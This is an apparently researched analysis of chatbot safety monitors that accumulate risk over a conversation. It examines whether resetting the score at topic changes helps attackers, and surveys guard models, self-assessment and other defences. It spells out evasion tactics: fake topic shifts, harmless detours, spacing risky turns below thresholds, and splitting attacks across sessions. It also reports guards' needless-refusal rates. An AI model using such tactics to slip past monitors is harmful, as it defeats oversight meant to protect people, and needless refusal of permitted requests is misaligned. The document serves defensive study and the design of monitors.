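An attacker probably can, because a topic-shift detector relies on the user's messages, which the attacker writes. Apparently nobody has tested an attack on a reset triggered by a change of topic, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of arithmetic about the reset rules and tests of monitors with similar weaknesses.

### What the attacker controls and may know

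The attacker controls the wording, order and number of their messages, including how many are harmless, and influences the model's replies through them. They can't change the monitor's rule, threshold or stored score. They normally can't see the score either, but they can see when the monitor blocks something.

A designer should assume that the attacker knows about the reset. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, make this assumption about a much simpler kind of monitor, following Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence must not depend on keeping its workings secret. Mishra and colleagues suggest leaving thresholds and signal definitions out of the explanations a monitor gives to users. Withholding these details may slow an attacker, but anyone who tries often enough could notice that the monitor tolerates more after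 a change of subject.

Resetting the baseline gives an attacker another component to fool. Besides keeping the risk estimates of their turns low, they can try to make the system declare a new topic.

### False topic changes and real detours

In a false topic change, the attacker pursues the same aim but makes the next step look like part of another subject. The monitor then discards evidence about a plan still under way. The detector may be correct by its own definition, because the subject can change without the attacker's purpose changing.

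In a real detour, the attacker talks about something else for a while and then returns to the old subject. Better topic detection doesn't help, because the topic really has changed twice. Even a perfect detector would trigger a reset when the attacker leaves the subject and again when they return, while the earlier turns stay in the model's input.

Crescendo-style escalation builds each request on the model's last reply, so an attacker who fakes a complete change of topic may lose the benefit of that reply. But detectors make many of their errors when a conversation moves to a relevant but different topic, and a small move of that kind could trigger a reset while keeping most of the connection.

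*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) contains the closest published example of a false topic change. Its monitor looks for cyberattacks split across many accounts. It embeds each request and clusters similar ones, so that weak signs of risk in related requests add up. Six people attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and cluster assignments.

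The attackers found that using different vocabulary for related tasks could cause the embedding model to miss the connection between them. The monitor then split one attack across several neighbouring clusters, which delayed its review. A false topic change would have the same effect on a monitor that resets its baseline, because the monitor would treat parts of one plan as separate matters.

The exercise also exposed the opposite fault, in which ambiguous requests stayed in the clusters' memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to address both problems, but they say an attacker who works hard enough at disguising the tasks can still hide evidence.

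### How much risk a reset can hide

The amount of risk an attacker can hide follows from the reset rule. Suppose that each segment adds a net risk of $s$ to the score, and that the monitor carries over a fraction $c$ at each declared topic change. After $n$ segments, the score is

$$S_n = s + cs + c^2s + \dots + c^{n-1}s = s\,\frac{1-c^n}{1-c},$$

which approaches the limit given earlier, $s/(1-c)$. If the alarm threshold is $A$, the attack can continue indefinitely without an alarm as long as

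$$s < A(1-c).$$

With a threshold of 4, a full reset ($c = 0$) hides any risk below 4 per segment, and half carry-over ($c = 0.5$) hides any risk below 2. Without a reset ($c = 1$), any steady positive risk eventually sets off the alarm, and a risk of 0.5 per segment does so in the eighth segment.

An attacker who knows the rule can do slightly better by taking more risk in the first segment, when there is nothing to carry over. The total over $n$ segments can then come close to

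$$A + (n-1)\,A(1-c).$$

| Rule, with an alarm threshold of 4 | Steady risk hidden per segment | Most risk hidden over five segments |
|---|---|---|
| No reset | None | Just under 4 |
| Half carry-over | Just under 2 | Just under 12 |
| Full reset | Just under 4 | Just under 20 |

In the earlier example, where the normal risk estimate was 5%, a turn estimated at 12% added 0.95 to the score. Without a reset, an attacker could take four such turns, and the fifth would set off the alarm. Over five segments, they could take 12 such turns without setting it off under half carry-over, and 20 under a full reset.

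Raising the threshold weakens security much less than resetting the monitor. If the threshold goes from 4 to 5 and the monitor never resets, the attacker can hide one more unit of risk over the whole conversation. A full reset lets them hide up to four more units at every declared topic change.

Engineers who protect sensors against tampering use a similar measure. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) calculates how far "zero-alarm attacks", which never set off the detector, can distort the system's estimates. It compares detectors only after adjusting them to the same false-alarm rate. The same caution applies here, because if half carry-over prevents enough false alarms, an operator could lower the threshold and recover some of the lost security.

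A monitor that carries over half its score at each reset would have to lower its threshold to about 1.33 to let an attacker hide no more over five segments than a monitor with no resets and a threshold of 4. At that threshold, a single turn that adds 1.5, like the gardener's question about pesticides, would set off the alarm.

The bound measures how much the monitor can miss but doesn't predict whether the attack will work. If the attack needs one openly dangerous request, that request may set off the alarm by itself. With a normal risk estimate of 5% and a threshold of 4, any turn estimated at about 75% or more sets off the alarm, even right after a full reset. A reset mainly helps attackers who can reach their goal using only turns that look mildly risky.

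### Harmless turns already buy some room

An attacker can use calm turns to lower Yan and colleagues' cumulative-sum score even if the monitor never resets. A full reset makes this weakness much easier to exploit, because a single declared topic change erases the score.

*Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) analyses the same tactic against a cumulative sum used to monitor a power grid. The attacker knows how the measurements behave with and without an attack, and alternates between attacking and pausing to keep the accumulated evidence below the threshold. According to the paper, this works especially well when operators tolerate very few false alarms, because the threshold must then be high. Chatbot operators have the same reason to set a high threshold, since nearly all their users are harmless.

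Some monitors restore trust in a user quickly. In *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, the trust score has a maximum of 4. Each detected manipulation subtracts 2 points and each harmless turn restores 0.5, so four harmless turns undo one detection, whether or not the topic changes. The design also keeps a cumulative count of manipulations, which harmless turns presumably don't reduce. But each past manipulation adds only 0.03 to later increases in the risk score, so the lasting penalty is small.

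### Should a change of topic lower suspicion?

A change of topic is evidence about the user only if attackers and harmless users change topic at different rates. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{topic change} \mid \text{attacker})}{P(\text{topic change} \mid \text{harmless user})}.$$

Suppose there is one attacker for every 10,000 harmless users, and suspicious turns have raised the odds that a particular user is an attacker from 1:10,000 to 1:50. The user then changes the subject. If harmless users do this with probability 0.3 and attackers who don't know about the reset do it with probability 0.1, the odds fall by a factor of three, to 1:150, not to the 1:10,000 that a full reset implies.

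A full reset would be justified only if the topic change cancelled a 200-fold increase in the odds. Attackers would then have to change topic 200 times less often than harmless users, with a probability of only 0.0015. Half carry-over requires a smaller difference. If the score measures the logarithm of the odds, halving it cuts the 200-fold increase to about 14-fold, which would be right if attackers changed topic with a probability of about 0.02.

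Attackers who know about the reset have a reason to change topic more often. If they change topic with probability 0.9, the odds rise from 1:50 to 3:50. The table shows the result when only some attackers know about the reset.

| Share of attackers who know about the reset | Average probability that an attacker changes topic | Odds after a topic change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1:150 |
| A quarter | 0.3 | 1:50 |
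| Half | 0.5 | 1:30 |
| All | 0.9 | 3:50 |

If the rate at which attackers change topic is a quarter, a topic change is no evidence either way, and at higher rates it should make the monitor more suspicious. Introducing a reset changes what attackers do, so a rate measured beforehand may soon be wrong.

These probabilities are invented, and it isn't clear that unaware attackers change topic less often than harmless users. The comparisons by Mishra and colleagues give conflicting evidence. If both groups change topic equally often, a topic change should leave the odds at 1:50.

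The argument also assumes that the earlier evidence was about the user. If the score rose only because pesticides are a sensitive subject, the monitor should never have reached odds of 1:50. Correcting that mistake is a good reason to lower the score, whether or not the user changes the subject.

None of this justifies treating a topic change as suspicious in itself. If a user shows no other signs of risk, a topic change raises the odds that they are an attacker from 1:10,000 to only 3:10,000, even if every attacker knows about the reset. If a monitor raised an alarm for topic changes alone, almost all the users it flagged would be harmless.

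### Attacks hidden among harmless turns

Mishra and colleagues tested the attack closest to a detour, which they call context stuffing. It buries a harmful request among long, unrelated harmless turns. Each conversation has eight user turns.

The table gives each detector's AUROC on these conversations. For the detectors that learn from example attacks, the last column shows how well they did after training only on the benchmark's four other attack types.

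| Detector | AUROC | AUROC without training on context stuffing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of drift, disclosure and declining refusals | 0.255 | Not applicable |
| Drift alone, highest turn | 0.792 | Not applicable |
| Drift alone, sliding window | 0.875 | Not applicable |
| Small network that follows the signals turn by turn | 0.974 | 0.636 |
| The same network, trained to ignore the type of attack | Not reported | 0.762 |
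| The same network, trained to make different attack types look statistically alike | Not reported | 0.461 |
| Two guard models reading the full transcript | 1.000 | Not applicable |

The small network's AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.636 when its training data did not include this type of attack, and one of the two methods meant to help it generalize lowered the score to below chance. A learned monitor might therefore handle the detours in its training data but miss a new pattern. The guard models did not need such training, but their perfect scores are weak evidence because the test conversations were written from templates.

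The researchers expected the harmless padding to keep drift low, yet drift alone still ranked most attacks above the harmless conversations. But drift would be a poor defence in practice, because the harmless conversations in this test had to cover the same subjects as the attacks, a restriction ordinary users don't have.

Context stuffing is also a weak test of a reset. Its danger is concentrated in one request, so discarding the score from the harmless turns before it would lose little evidence. A reset does the most damage when risk builds up over several segments separated by harmless detours.

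Mishra and colleagues describe a test that comes closer to this but give no results for it. The test would insert harmless turns between the parts of an existing attack, then measure how much the score changes and how much later the alarm comes. They say two questions remain open: how hard it is to keep all three of their signals low at once, and whether combining signals makes evasion meaningfully harder.

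In Corll's test, the system missed 54 of 588 attacks. In 15 of these, the risk escalated after a harmless opening, which lowered the share of turns that contained suspicious phrases. Corll had built 100 attacks of this type, so the system missed 15% of them, compared with 8% of the others (39 of 488). The groups also differed in the phrases they used, so harmless openings may not explain the whole difference. All 100 attacks with harmless openings were synthetic, and a real attacker could add as many harmless turns as they liked.

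A reset might have helped catch some of those 15 attacks. If the topic-shift detector had flagged a new topic after the harmless opening, the opening turns would no longer have diluted the score. A reset could not have helped in this way with a cumulative sum, so whether a reset helps or hinders an attacker depends on the scoring formula as well as the detector.

### Older attacks on a moving baseline

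Security researchers studied a related problem long before chatbots. An anomaly detector learns what is normal, such as ordinary traffic on a computer network, and flags anything too different. Because normal traffic changes, the detector has to keep learning. An attacker can exploit this with a method called poisoning, sending data that is slightly unusual but still acceptable to gradually teach the detector to treat the planned attack as normal.

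Kloft and Laskov analysed a detector that stores the average of past data points and flags any new point more than a distance $r$ from it. The attacker's best strategy is to keep adding points at the edge of the permitted distance, in the direction of the planned attack. Let $D_i$ be how far the average has moved after $i$ such points, measured in multiples of $r$. If the detector starts with $n$ points and remembers everything, then

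$$D_i \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

If its memory always holds the equivalent of $n$ points, the shift is instead

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}.$$

With $n = 100$, an attacker needs 500 points to move the average by five times the permitted distance if the detector has limited memory, but at least 14,700 if it keeps all past data. Kloft and Laskov conclude that a detector with limited memory isn't secure without further restrictions on the attacker. They also note that keeping all past data defeats the purpose of an adaptive detector, because the detector becomes very slow to follow legitimate changes.

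A moving anchor has the same weakness. An anchor that averages the last three turns corresponds roughly to $n = 3$, so an attacker could move it by the full permitted distance every three turns. (The comparison is loose because drift measures angles between embeddings, whereas these formulas use ordinary distances.)

Replacing the anchor at a declared topic change means an attacker no longer has to move gradually. The detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed flags any point beyond the permitted distance, so the attacker has to advance in small steps. A topic reset accepts a large jump and makes the new position the anchor. The operator then has to rely on other signals to notice that the jump was part of an attack.

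Kloft and Laskov found that limiting the attacker's share of the data gives much better protection. If that share is $\nu$, the expected shift of a detector with limited memory never exceeds

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can move the average by at most 0.11 times the permitted distance, however long the attack lasts. At 50%, the limit is the full permitted distance. These limits apply if the detector accepts all the harmless data, but an attack could eventually move the average so far that the detector rejects some of it.

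The limit barely protects a baseline learned from one conversation, because the attacker writes every user message in it. It is more useful for a normal risk level learned from many users. Attackers who supply one conversation in 10,000 can hardly move that level, unless the system learns mostly from a small group of accounts they control.

Poisoning can fail even against detectors that keep learning. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested it on detectors that monitor industrial equipment. These detectors learn to reproduce normal sensor readings and flag any readings they reproduce badly. Small attacks on synthetic signals succeeded. Larger ones always triggered an alert, either on the poisoning data or on a clean sample used as a check. The attacker could not alter that sample, but a monitor that replaces its anchor has no such fixed reference.

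Longer memory also helped in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020). Detectors that examined longer sequences of readings were harder to poison, and their overall ability to detect attacks fell by only 2–4%. Industrial machines behave much more regularly than people do, so a long memory might cause more false alarms in a chatbot monitor.

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested monitors that tracked the prediction errors of simulated robots. The monitors missed disturbances that swung equally far in both directions, because these left no lasting change. Such disturbances resemble a detour and return in a conversation. The experiments covered only simulated movement, so they show at most that the weakness isn't limited to conversations.

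### Splitting the work across conversations

An attacker can also get a fresh risk score by starting a new conversation. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) used prompt logs recovered from attackers' computers, and described splitting risky work across sessions and files as an effective way around models' safeguards. *Magnet* (2026) explains that detectors that judge each session separately miss this because each part of a harmful project can look harmless alone.

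Evidence of an attack can be spread very thinly. In the benchmark in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), only 109 user turns across about 1,100 sessions belong to attacks, and about 1,000 of those sessions contain no part of an attack.

Brown and colleagues give the best available indication of how much less a monitor catches when it can't connect the parts of an attack. They tested attacks that split a cybersecurity task into ordinary-looking pieces. A standard monitor caught essentially every attack at modest false-positive rates when all the pieces were in one context, but only 20% when separate agents handled the pieces, each with its own context. The attacks may also have differed in other ways, so the separation may not explain the whole gap.

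A full reset creates a similar separation inside one conversation. The comparison is weaker for a monitor that resets its score but still reads the whole transcript every turn, because it could detect the connection from the text.

Pooling evidence across accounts recovered part of the loss. In a separate test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor of Brown and colleagues caught 65.8% of attacks, while a standard monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate of 1.47%. When the ratio was ten to one, the clustering monitor caught 81–87% and the standard monitor caught 75%, at similar false-positive rates. The advantage shrinks as attacks become rarer, and they are probably much rarer in ordinary chatbot traffic than in either test.

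A full reset is more useful than a new conversation to an attacker who has spent several turns preparing the model. A new conversation normally removes the earlier turns from the model's input, so the attacker loses any jailbreak, harmful answer or gradual change in the model's behaviour that those turns produced. A full reset clears the monitor's score but leaves all of that in place. The reset adds little danger for attacks whose parts don't depend on one another, because the attacker could open a new conversation instead.

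## Which designs reduce false alarms without forgetting the past?

A monitor can discard an old topic and keep the earlier evidence if it stores the two separately. It can also work without a topic-shift detector, either by lowering the risk score only after a long calm spell or by reassessing the whole conversation at every turn. Researchers have tested several designs that assess the whole conversation, but the others are still proposals.

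### Separate records for topic and risk

In this design, the topic record holds the anchor and the normal risk level for the current subject. A declared topic change replaces both. The risk record holds the accumulated score and a list of events, such as a harmful answer, a disclosed secret or a message that matches a known jailbreak. A topic change can't clear the risk record. An event leaves the list only when the model can no longer read it, even in summary, or when a human reviewer marks the entry as a mistake.

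A user who switches from gardening questions to tax questions therefore causes no lasting drift warning, but a harmful answer stays on record whatever the user asks next.

The design prevents only false alarms caused by drift or an outdated baseline. The gardener's earlier questions about pesticides still count toward the accumulated score, so the monitor also needs a fair way to weigh old evidence.

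### Counting repeated evidence once

Ten risky-looking questions about pesticides are weaker evidence than ten about subjects unrelated to each other. A monitor that gives one pesticide question a high risk score will probably score the next one high too, so the second score adds little evidence, but a cumulative sum still counts both in full.

Standard statistics gives a correction. Suppose that $n$ turns add $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to the score in log-odds, and that every pair of turns has the same correlation, $\rho$. If the turn scores follow bell curves with the same spread for attackers and harmless users, the combined evidence is

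$$\frac{x_1 + \dots + x_n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

When $\rho$ is 0, the score is the ordinary sum. When $\rho$ is 1, it is the average, so ten identical turns count as one. When $\rho$ is 0.8 and each turn adds 1.5, one turn scores 1.5, two score 1.67 and ten score 1.83.

The table compares two invented conversations in which every turn adds 1.5. One has ten questions about pesticides, and the other has a single risky turn on each of three unrelated subjects. The alarm threshold is 4.

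| Rule | Ten turns on one subject | Three turns on unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No reset | 15 (alarm) | 4.5 (alarm) |
| Full reset | 15 (alarm) | 1.5 |
| Half carry-over | 15 (alarm) | 2.6 |
| Decay, keeping 80% each turn | 6.7 (alarm) | 3.7 |
| Correction for correlation | 1.8 | 4.5 (alarm) |

Only the correction for correlation treats unrelated signals as stronger evidence than related ones, however old they are. Decay gives a signal less weight as it ages, even if no later signal has repeated it.

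The correction also means that an attacker who triggers a false topic change causes false alarms instead of hiding evidence. If the detector wrongly splits two pesticide questions into separate topics, the monitor treats them as independent and the score rises from 1.67 to 3.

The drawback is that ten escalating requests about one poison would also score only 1.8. To avoid this, the monitor can subtract the topic's contribution to each risk estimate, which presumably causes most of the correlation. Suppose harmless questions about pesticides typically have a risk estimate of 19%. If the monitor uses that as the baseline, an ordinary question adds nothing to the score, a question estimated at 40% adds about 1.0, and four such questions set off the alarm.

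An attacker could exploit this version by making the conversation appear to be about a sensitive subject, where the monitor tolerates more.

Repeated evidence should count for less, but separate pieces of dangerous information can matter more in combination. Mishra and colleagues' record of disclosures counts each type of fact about a person once, so repeating a phone number adds nothing. New facts about the same person count for more as they accumulate, because the formula squares the share of the profile disclosed so far. If the profile has six items, that factor is 0.25 after three and 1 after all six.

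### Waiting for a calm spell

Mishra and colleagues suggest two rules for a monitor but tested neither. The first uses hysteresis, which means setting a stricter condition for leaving a state than for entering it. A thermostat, for example, may turn the heating on at 18 degrees but not off until the room reaches 20. Similarly, the monitor would clear a user's risk only after a sustained run of low scores. The second rule would treat repeated scores just below the threshold as a sign of risk.

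Suppose an attacker repeats a cycle of one risky turn that adds 1.5 to the risk score and three calm turns that each subtract 0.5. A cumulative sum returns to zero after every cycle and never reaches an alarm threshold of 4. If the monitor instead lowers the score only after five calm turns in a row, the score rises from 1.5 to 3 to 4.5, and the third risky turn triggers the alarm.

A harmless user whose work regularly touches on sensitive subjects would suffer in the same way. If each turn is calm with probability $q$, independently of the others, the average wait for $m$ calm turns in a row is

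$$\frac{1-q^m}{(1-q)\,q^m}$$

turns. For a run of five, someone whose turns are calm 90% of the time waits about 7 turns. At 70%, the wait is about 16 turns, which is longer than most recorded chats.

With hysteresis, an attacker can still take almost 4 units of risk, ask five harmless questions, and start again, so the total risk they can hide is still unlimited. But hysteresis at least forces them to add five calm turns each time.

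Mishra and colleagues also suggest adding "policy-topic transition features", but don't define them. Presumably these would record moves between subjects that the safety policy treats differently, such as from gardening to poisons, rather than every change of subject. A monitor could give such a move extra weight when it follows a refusal or a score close to the threshold. However, nobody seems to have measured whether attackers make these moves more often than other users.

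### Judging the whole transcript

A guard model that reads the full conversation needs no topic-shift detector and no rule for carrying a score forward. Its input includes both the gardener's switch to taxes and the jailbreak ten turns earlier, though whether it classifies them correctly depends on the model.

Two small guard models performed very differently on Mishra and colleagues' human-written attacks. Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.997, while Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion, had an AUROC of 0.695. Llama Guard 3 had scored 0.996 on the researchers' synthetic benchmark, so that score was a poor predictor of its performance on human-written attacks.

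Both guards also have a reported false-positive rate of 100% at the threshold that catches 90% of attacks. This is plausible for Llama Guard. If it gave only yes-or-no answers, flagging 39% of the attacks and no harmless chats would produce an AUROC of 0.695, and it could catch 90% only by flagging everything. Qwen3Guard's AUROC of 0.997 limits its false-positive rate at that threshold to about 6%, even if many scores were tied, so the reported figure must be wrong or come from a threshold set on other data. The test therefore shows that Qwen3Guard ranks conversations well, but not how often it would raise false alarms in practice. Three-turn conversations are also too short to show how either guard handles long chats with many topics.

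The running costs are less clear than the paper's conclusions suggest.

| Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Drift, disclosure and refusal signals | 73 milliseconds per turn in an 8-turn conversation, 1,743 in a 128-turn one |
| Llama Guard 3 | 84 milliseconds per 8-turn transcript |
| Qwen3Guard | About 1.2 seconds per conversation, according to the text; the table of measurements has no figure |
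| GPT-4o mini as judge | 1–3 seconds and about $0.0003 per conversation |

In short conversations, Llama Guard took about as long as the signals that Mishra and colleagues present as needing less compute than guard models. At the price they give, using GPT-4o mini to judge a million conversations would cost about $300, though they call it too expensive even at moderate scale. The delay and the need to send private conversations to another company seem like better objections to the GPT-4o mini judge.

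Computation becomes a more serious problem when the guard reprocesses a long conversation at every turn. If all turns are the same length, a guard that starts from the beginning each time has processed $n(n+1)/2$ turns' worth of text by turn $n$, which is 36 after eight turns and 8,256 after 128.

A system can save money by running an expensive guard only when a cheaper one flags a problem. In Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a light classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them. The first classifier can then raise more false alarms without annoying users.

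A similar arrangement could replace a topic reset. When a cumulative sum crossed its threshold, the monitor would send the transcript to a stronger model, which would judge whether the score came from an attack or from several harmless subjects. The system would still miss any attack that the score missed, since the stronger model would read only flagged transcripts.

### Letting the chatbot assess its own conversation

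*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude to assess the conversation it has just had. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a human should review it and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence explanation. This avoids most of the computation needed to reread the conversation, because the model's cache already stores its processing of the earlier text. Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few words.

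The method adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a 23% overhead for an earlier system of separate classifiers.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, not the share of all misuse caught, because nobody knows how much misuse the classifier missed.

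Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the classifier flags 700 of them, with no false alarms. Self-assessment catches 78% of those 700, or 546. It might catch none of the other 300 or all of them, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 55% to 85%. False alarms from the classifier would add to the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so it evidently finds some cases the classifier misses.

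The false-positive rate has the same weakness, since some conversations counted as false alarms may be misuse that the classifier missed. If both rates are accurate and one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, there would be about 130 false alarms for each harmful conversation caught. The published rates also don't separate harmless conversations that change topic from those that stay on one topic.

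Anthropic uses self-assessment to find misuse after it happens and relies on other safeguards to block it. 凤凰网 reports that when researchers tested self-assessment as a live filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which messages the filter blocked and reword them. Running self-assessment silently gives attackers no such feedback, but it also can't stop the first harmful answer.

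According to the same report, Anthropic groups the flags by organization every night and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety team. An attacker can't clear this record of flags by changing the subject or opening a new chat.

### Weighing a harmless explanation

A monitor that looks only for signs of an attack may interpret a sudden change of subject as one. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train a model to consider a harmless explanation too. Before each reply, the model goes through four steps:

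1. List any signs of manipulation in the conversation, from a set of 11 that includes claims of authority and gradual escalation.
2. Describe a harmless and a harmful reading of what the user wants, and score each for plausibility from 1 to 10.
3. Combine these into a risk rating from 1 to 5.
4. Answer normally, answer with caution or decline, depending on the rating.

When the gardener asks about pesticides and then headache tablets, the harmless reading is that a person with a garden has a headache. That explains both questions easily, so the model should answer. If the user had first asked which poisons are hard to detect, the question about tablets would fit the harmful reading better.

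Miah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and attacked it with seven automated multi-turn methods, using 120 harmful goals. They measured excessive caution with two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Defence | Average attack success | Harmless prompts answered in full |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| Neural barrier function | 50.6% | 87.5% |
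| STAIR | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

STAIR also makes the model reason before answering, but doesn't have it compare two readings. It answered only about half of the harmless prompts, while TRACE answered as many as the undefended model. They were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the harmless reading. TRACE's training also reduced average attack success against Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%, so the method isn't specific to one model.

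The harmless prompts were single messages, so they can't show whether TRACE becomes too suspicious after a change of topic. Harmless multi-turn conversations are better evidence, and the model almost never found signs of manipulation at any turn in them. In attack conversations, it found at least one sign at 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. But the results don't separate harmless conversations that changed topic from the rest.

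The extra reasoning averaged 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 under attack. Both are far more than the few words of a self-assessment, and the user has to wait for the reasoning to finish before the reply begins.

### Asking before refusing

False alarms matter less if the monitor responds gently. Mishra and colleagues recommend four levels of response: ask the user to clarify, require extra confirmation, switch to a more cautious model and, if the risk continues, end the session. If a gardener asks about tablets, the monitor can ask why, and the gardener can simply answer.

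In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) tested TrajSafe, a monitor that learns what advice to give a chatbot. TrajSafe is a small language model that reads the conversation before each reply. It can privately advise the chatbot to ask about the user's intentions, leave out certain details, steer towards a safer goal or refuse. By default it gives no advice.

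Half of the training reward depended on preventing harm and half on restraint. In a harmless conversation, the monitor received full credit for restraint only if it never intervened. In a malicious conversation, it received full credit for intervening once or twice, and less if it intervened more often.

Guo and colleagues tested the monitor on 132 malicious and 146 harmless conversations with simulated users. The table compares it with the guard that prevented the most harm, a version of gpt-oss-safeguard that reads the conversation before the chatbot replies.

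| Chatbot | Defence | Malicious conversations with a harmful answer | Harmless conversations with a needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 86.4% | 8.9% |
| | gpt-oss-safeguard | 29.6% | 55.5% |
| | TrajSafe | 9.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 42.4% | 21.2% |
| | gpt-oss-safeguard | 14.4% | 62.3% |
| | TrajSafe | 0.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | None | 14.4% | 12.3% |
| | gpt-oss-safeguard | 6.1% | 53.4% |
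| | TrajSafe | 0.8% | 15.1% |

All the guards received the full history, so reading everything was not enough to match TrajSafe. But the comparison may understate what the guards can do, because their alarms only added a warning to the chatbot's instructions and didn't block anything.

TrajSafe intervened at about 5% of turns in harmless conversations, and needless refusals rose by less than three percentage points. These conversations came from harmless requests chosen because they sound harmful, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use. Each conversation also followed a plan towards one goal, so the test is weak evidence of how TrajSafe handles changes to an unrelated topic. TrajSafe increased the time per turn by 34%, from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds, while gpt-oss-safeguard increased it by 90%.

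### Keeping every turn within a safe region

In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (2026), Hanjiang Hu, Robey and Liu borrow an idea from the control of robots and other machines. A barrier function, $h$, takes the state of a system and returns a positive number inside a safe region and a negative one outside it. The controller allows an action only if the next state, $s_{t+1}$, satisfies

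$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge 0.$$

If the system starts in the safe region and every step passes this test, it never leaves.

For a chatbot, the state is a numerical representation of the conversation, and the filter blocks messages that would move the state outside the safe region. A jump from roses to taxes should cause no alarm, because both subjects lie well inside the region, however far apart they are. This is an advantage over measuring drift, which flags a conversation based on distance alone. But a neural network has to learn the region's boundary from examples, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the network learns it.

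In tests by Miah and colleagues, the barrier's protection varied widely by attack. It cut the success rate of ICON, which hides a request inside an authoritative-looking framework, from 86.7% without a defence to 7.5%. It cut X-Teaming's success rate only from 90.8% to 85.8%, and Crescendo's from 74.2% to 60.0%. Miah and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and may not have tuned the barrier as well as its inventors would have.

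### Lasting suspicion, privacy and misled judges

A long memory can turn occasional errors into lasting suspicion of harmless people. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, someone who has 300 harmless conversations has a 95% chance of at least one false flag. An organization with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 100 false flags daily, so a safety team has to compare the number of flags with the amount of use.

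False alarms would probably concentrate on people who do sensitive work, such as toxicologists and security researchers. Twenty flags for one toxicologist may all reflect the same harmless job. Correcting for correlated evidence is therefore at least as important across conversations as within one.

Keeping the evidence also means keeping information about the user. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that users can't see Claude's assessments and that Anthropic may retain flagged conversations for investigation. Anthropic says the system collects no additional data. A monitor could protect privacy better by storing only each event's type, score and turn number, but a reviewer would then have no text to consult when correcting a mistake.

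The judge may also be wrong because the attacker has misled it. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a jailbreak that gets a model to cooperate may also distort the model's assessment of its own actions. A separate monitor is less exposed to that problem, but it reads the same messages, so an attacker can try to deceive it too. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the format of TRACE's reasoning could try to manipulate it or avoid the 11 listed signs.

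Even without such tricks, an attacker can make the harmless reading more convincing by inventing an innocent reason for each new request. This resembles a false topic change, except that the attacker has to deceive a model that can compare the story with everything said so far. O'Shei expects operators to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that a model's reasoning can't override. The list of events in a separate risk record could be one such control, because a persuasive story at turn 20 wouldn't delete a harmful answer recorded at turn 5. The list would help only if the monitor had recognized that answer as harmful.

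## How should a reset rule be tested?

A useful test would run one monitor over the same conversations several times, varying only what it does to the risk score when the topic changes. This test could have some of the same flaws as past tests of other conversation-level monitors.

### Four sets of conversations

| | One topic | Several topics |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | A gardener asks only about roses and pesticides | The gardener goes on to headache tablets and taxes |
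| Attack | A user escalates step by step on one subject | A user makes the steps look like separate subjects, or takes harmless detours between them |

The harmless conversations with several topics show how many false alarms a reset prevents, and the attacks that cross apparent topic changes show how many attacks go undetected because of the reset. A perfect topic-shift detector would find no changes in the one-topic sets, so any difference between the rules there comes from the detector's mistakes.

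The experimenter should run the monitor with no reset, with a reset that keeps half the score, and with a full reset. Each reset rule should be tested twice, once with topic changes marked by the detector and once with changes marked by people. If a rule works only with the human marks, the detector is at fault. Another run should reset the score at random turns, as often as the detector does. If random resets work just as well, the benefit comes from discarding the old score, not from timing resets to topic changes, and simple decay would probably be enough.

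### Comparing the rules fairly

The experimenter should choose an alarm threshold for each reset rule so that all of them flag the same share of ordinary chats, then compare the share of attacks each rule catches. The experimenter would learn very little from giving every rule the same threshold, because with a cumulative sum, a full reset can never flag more conversations of any kind than no reset does.

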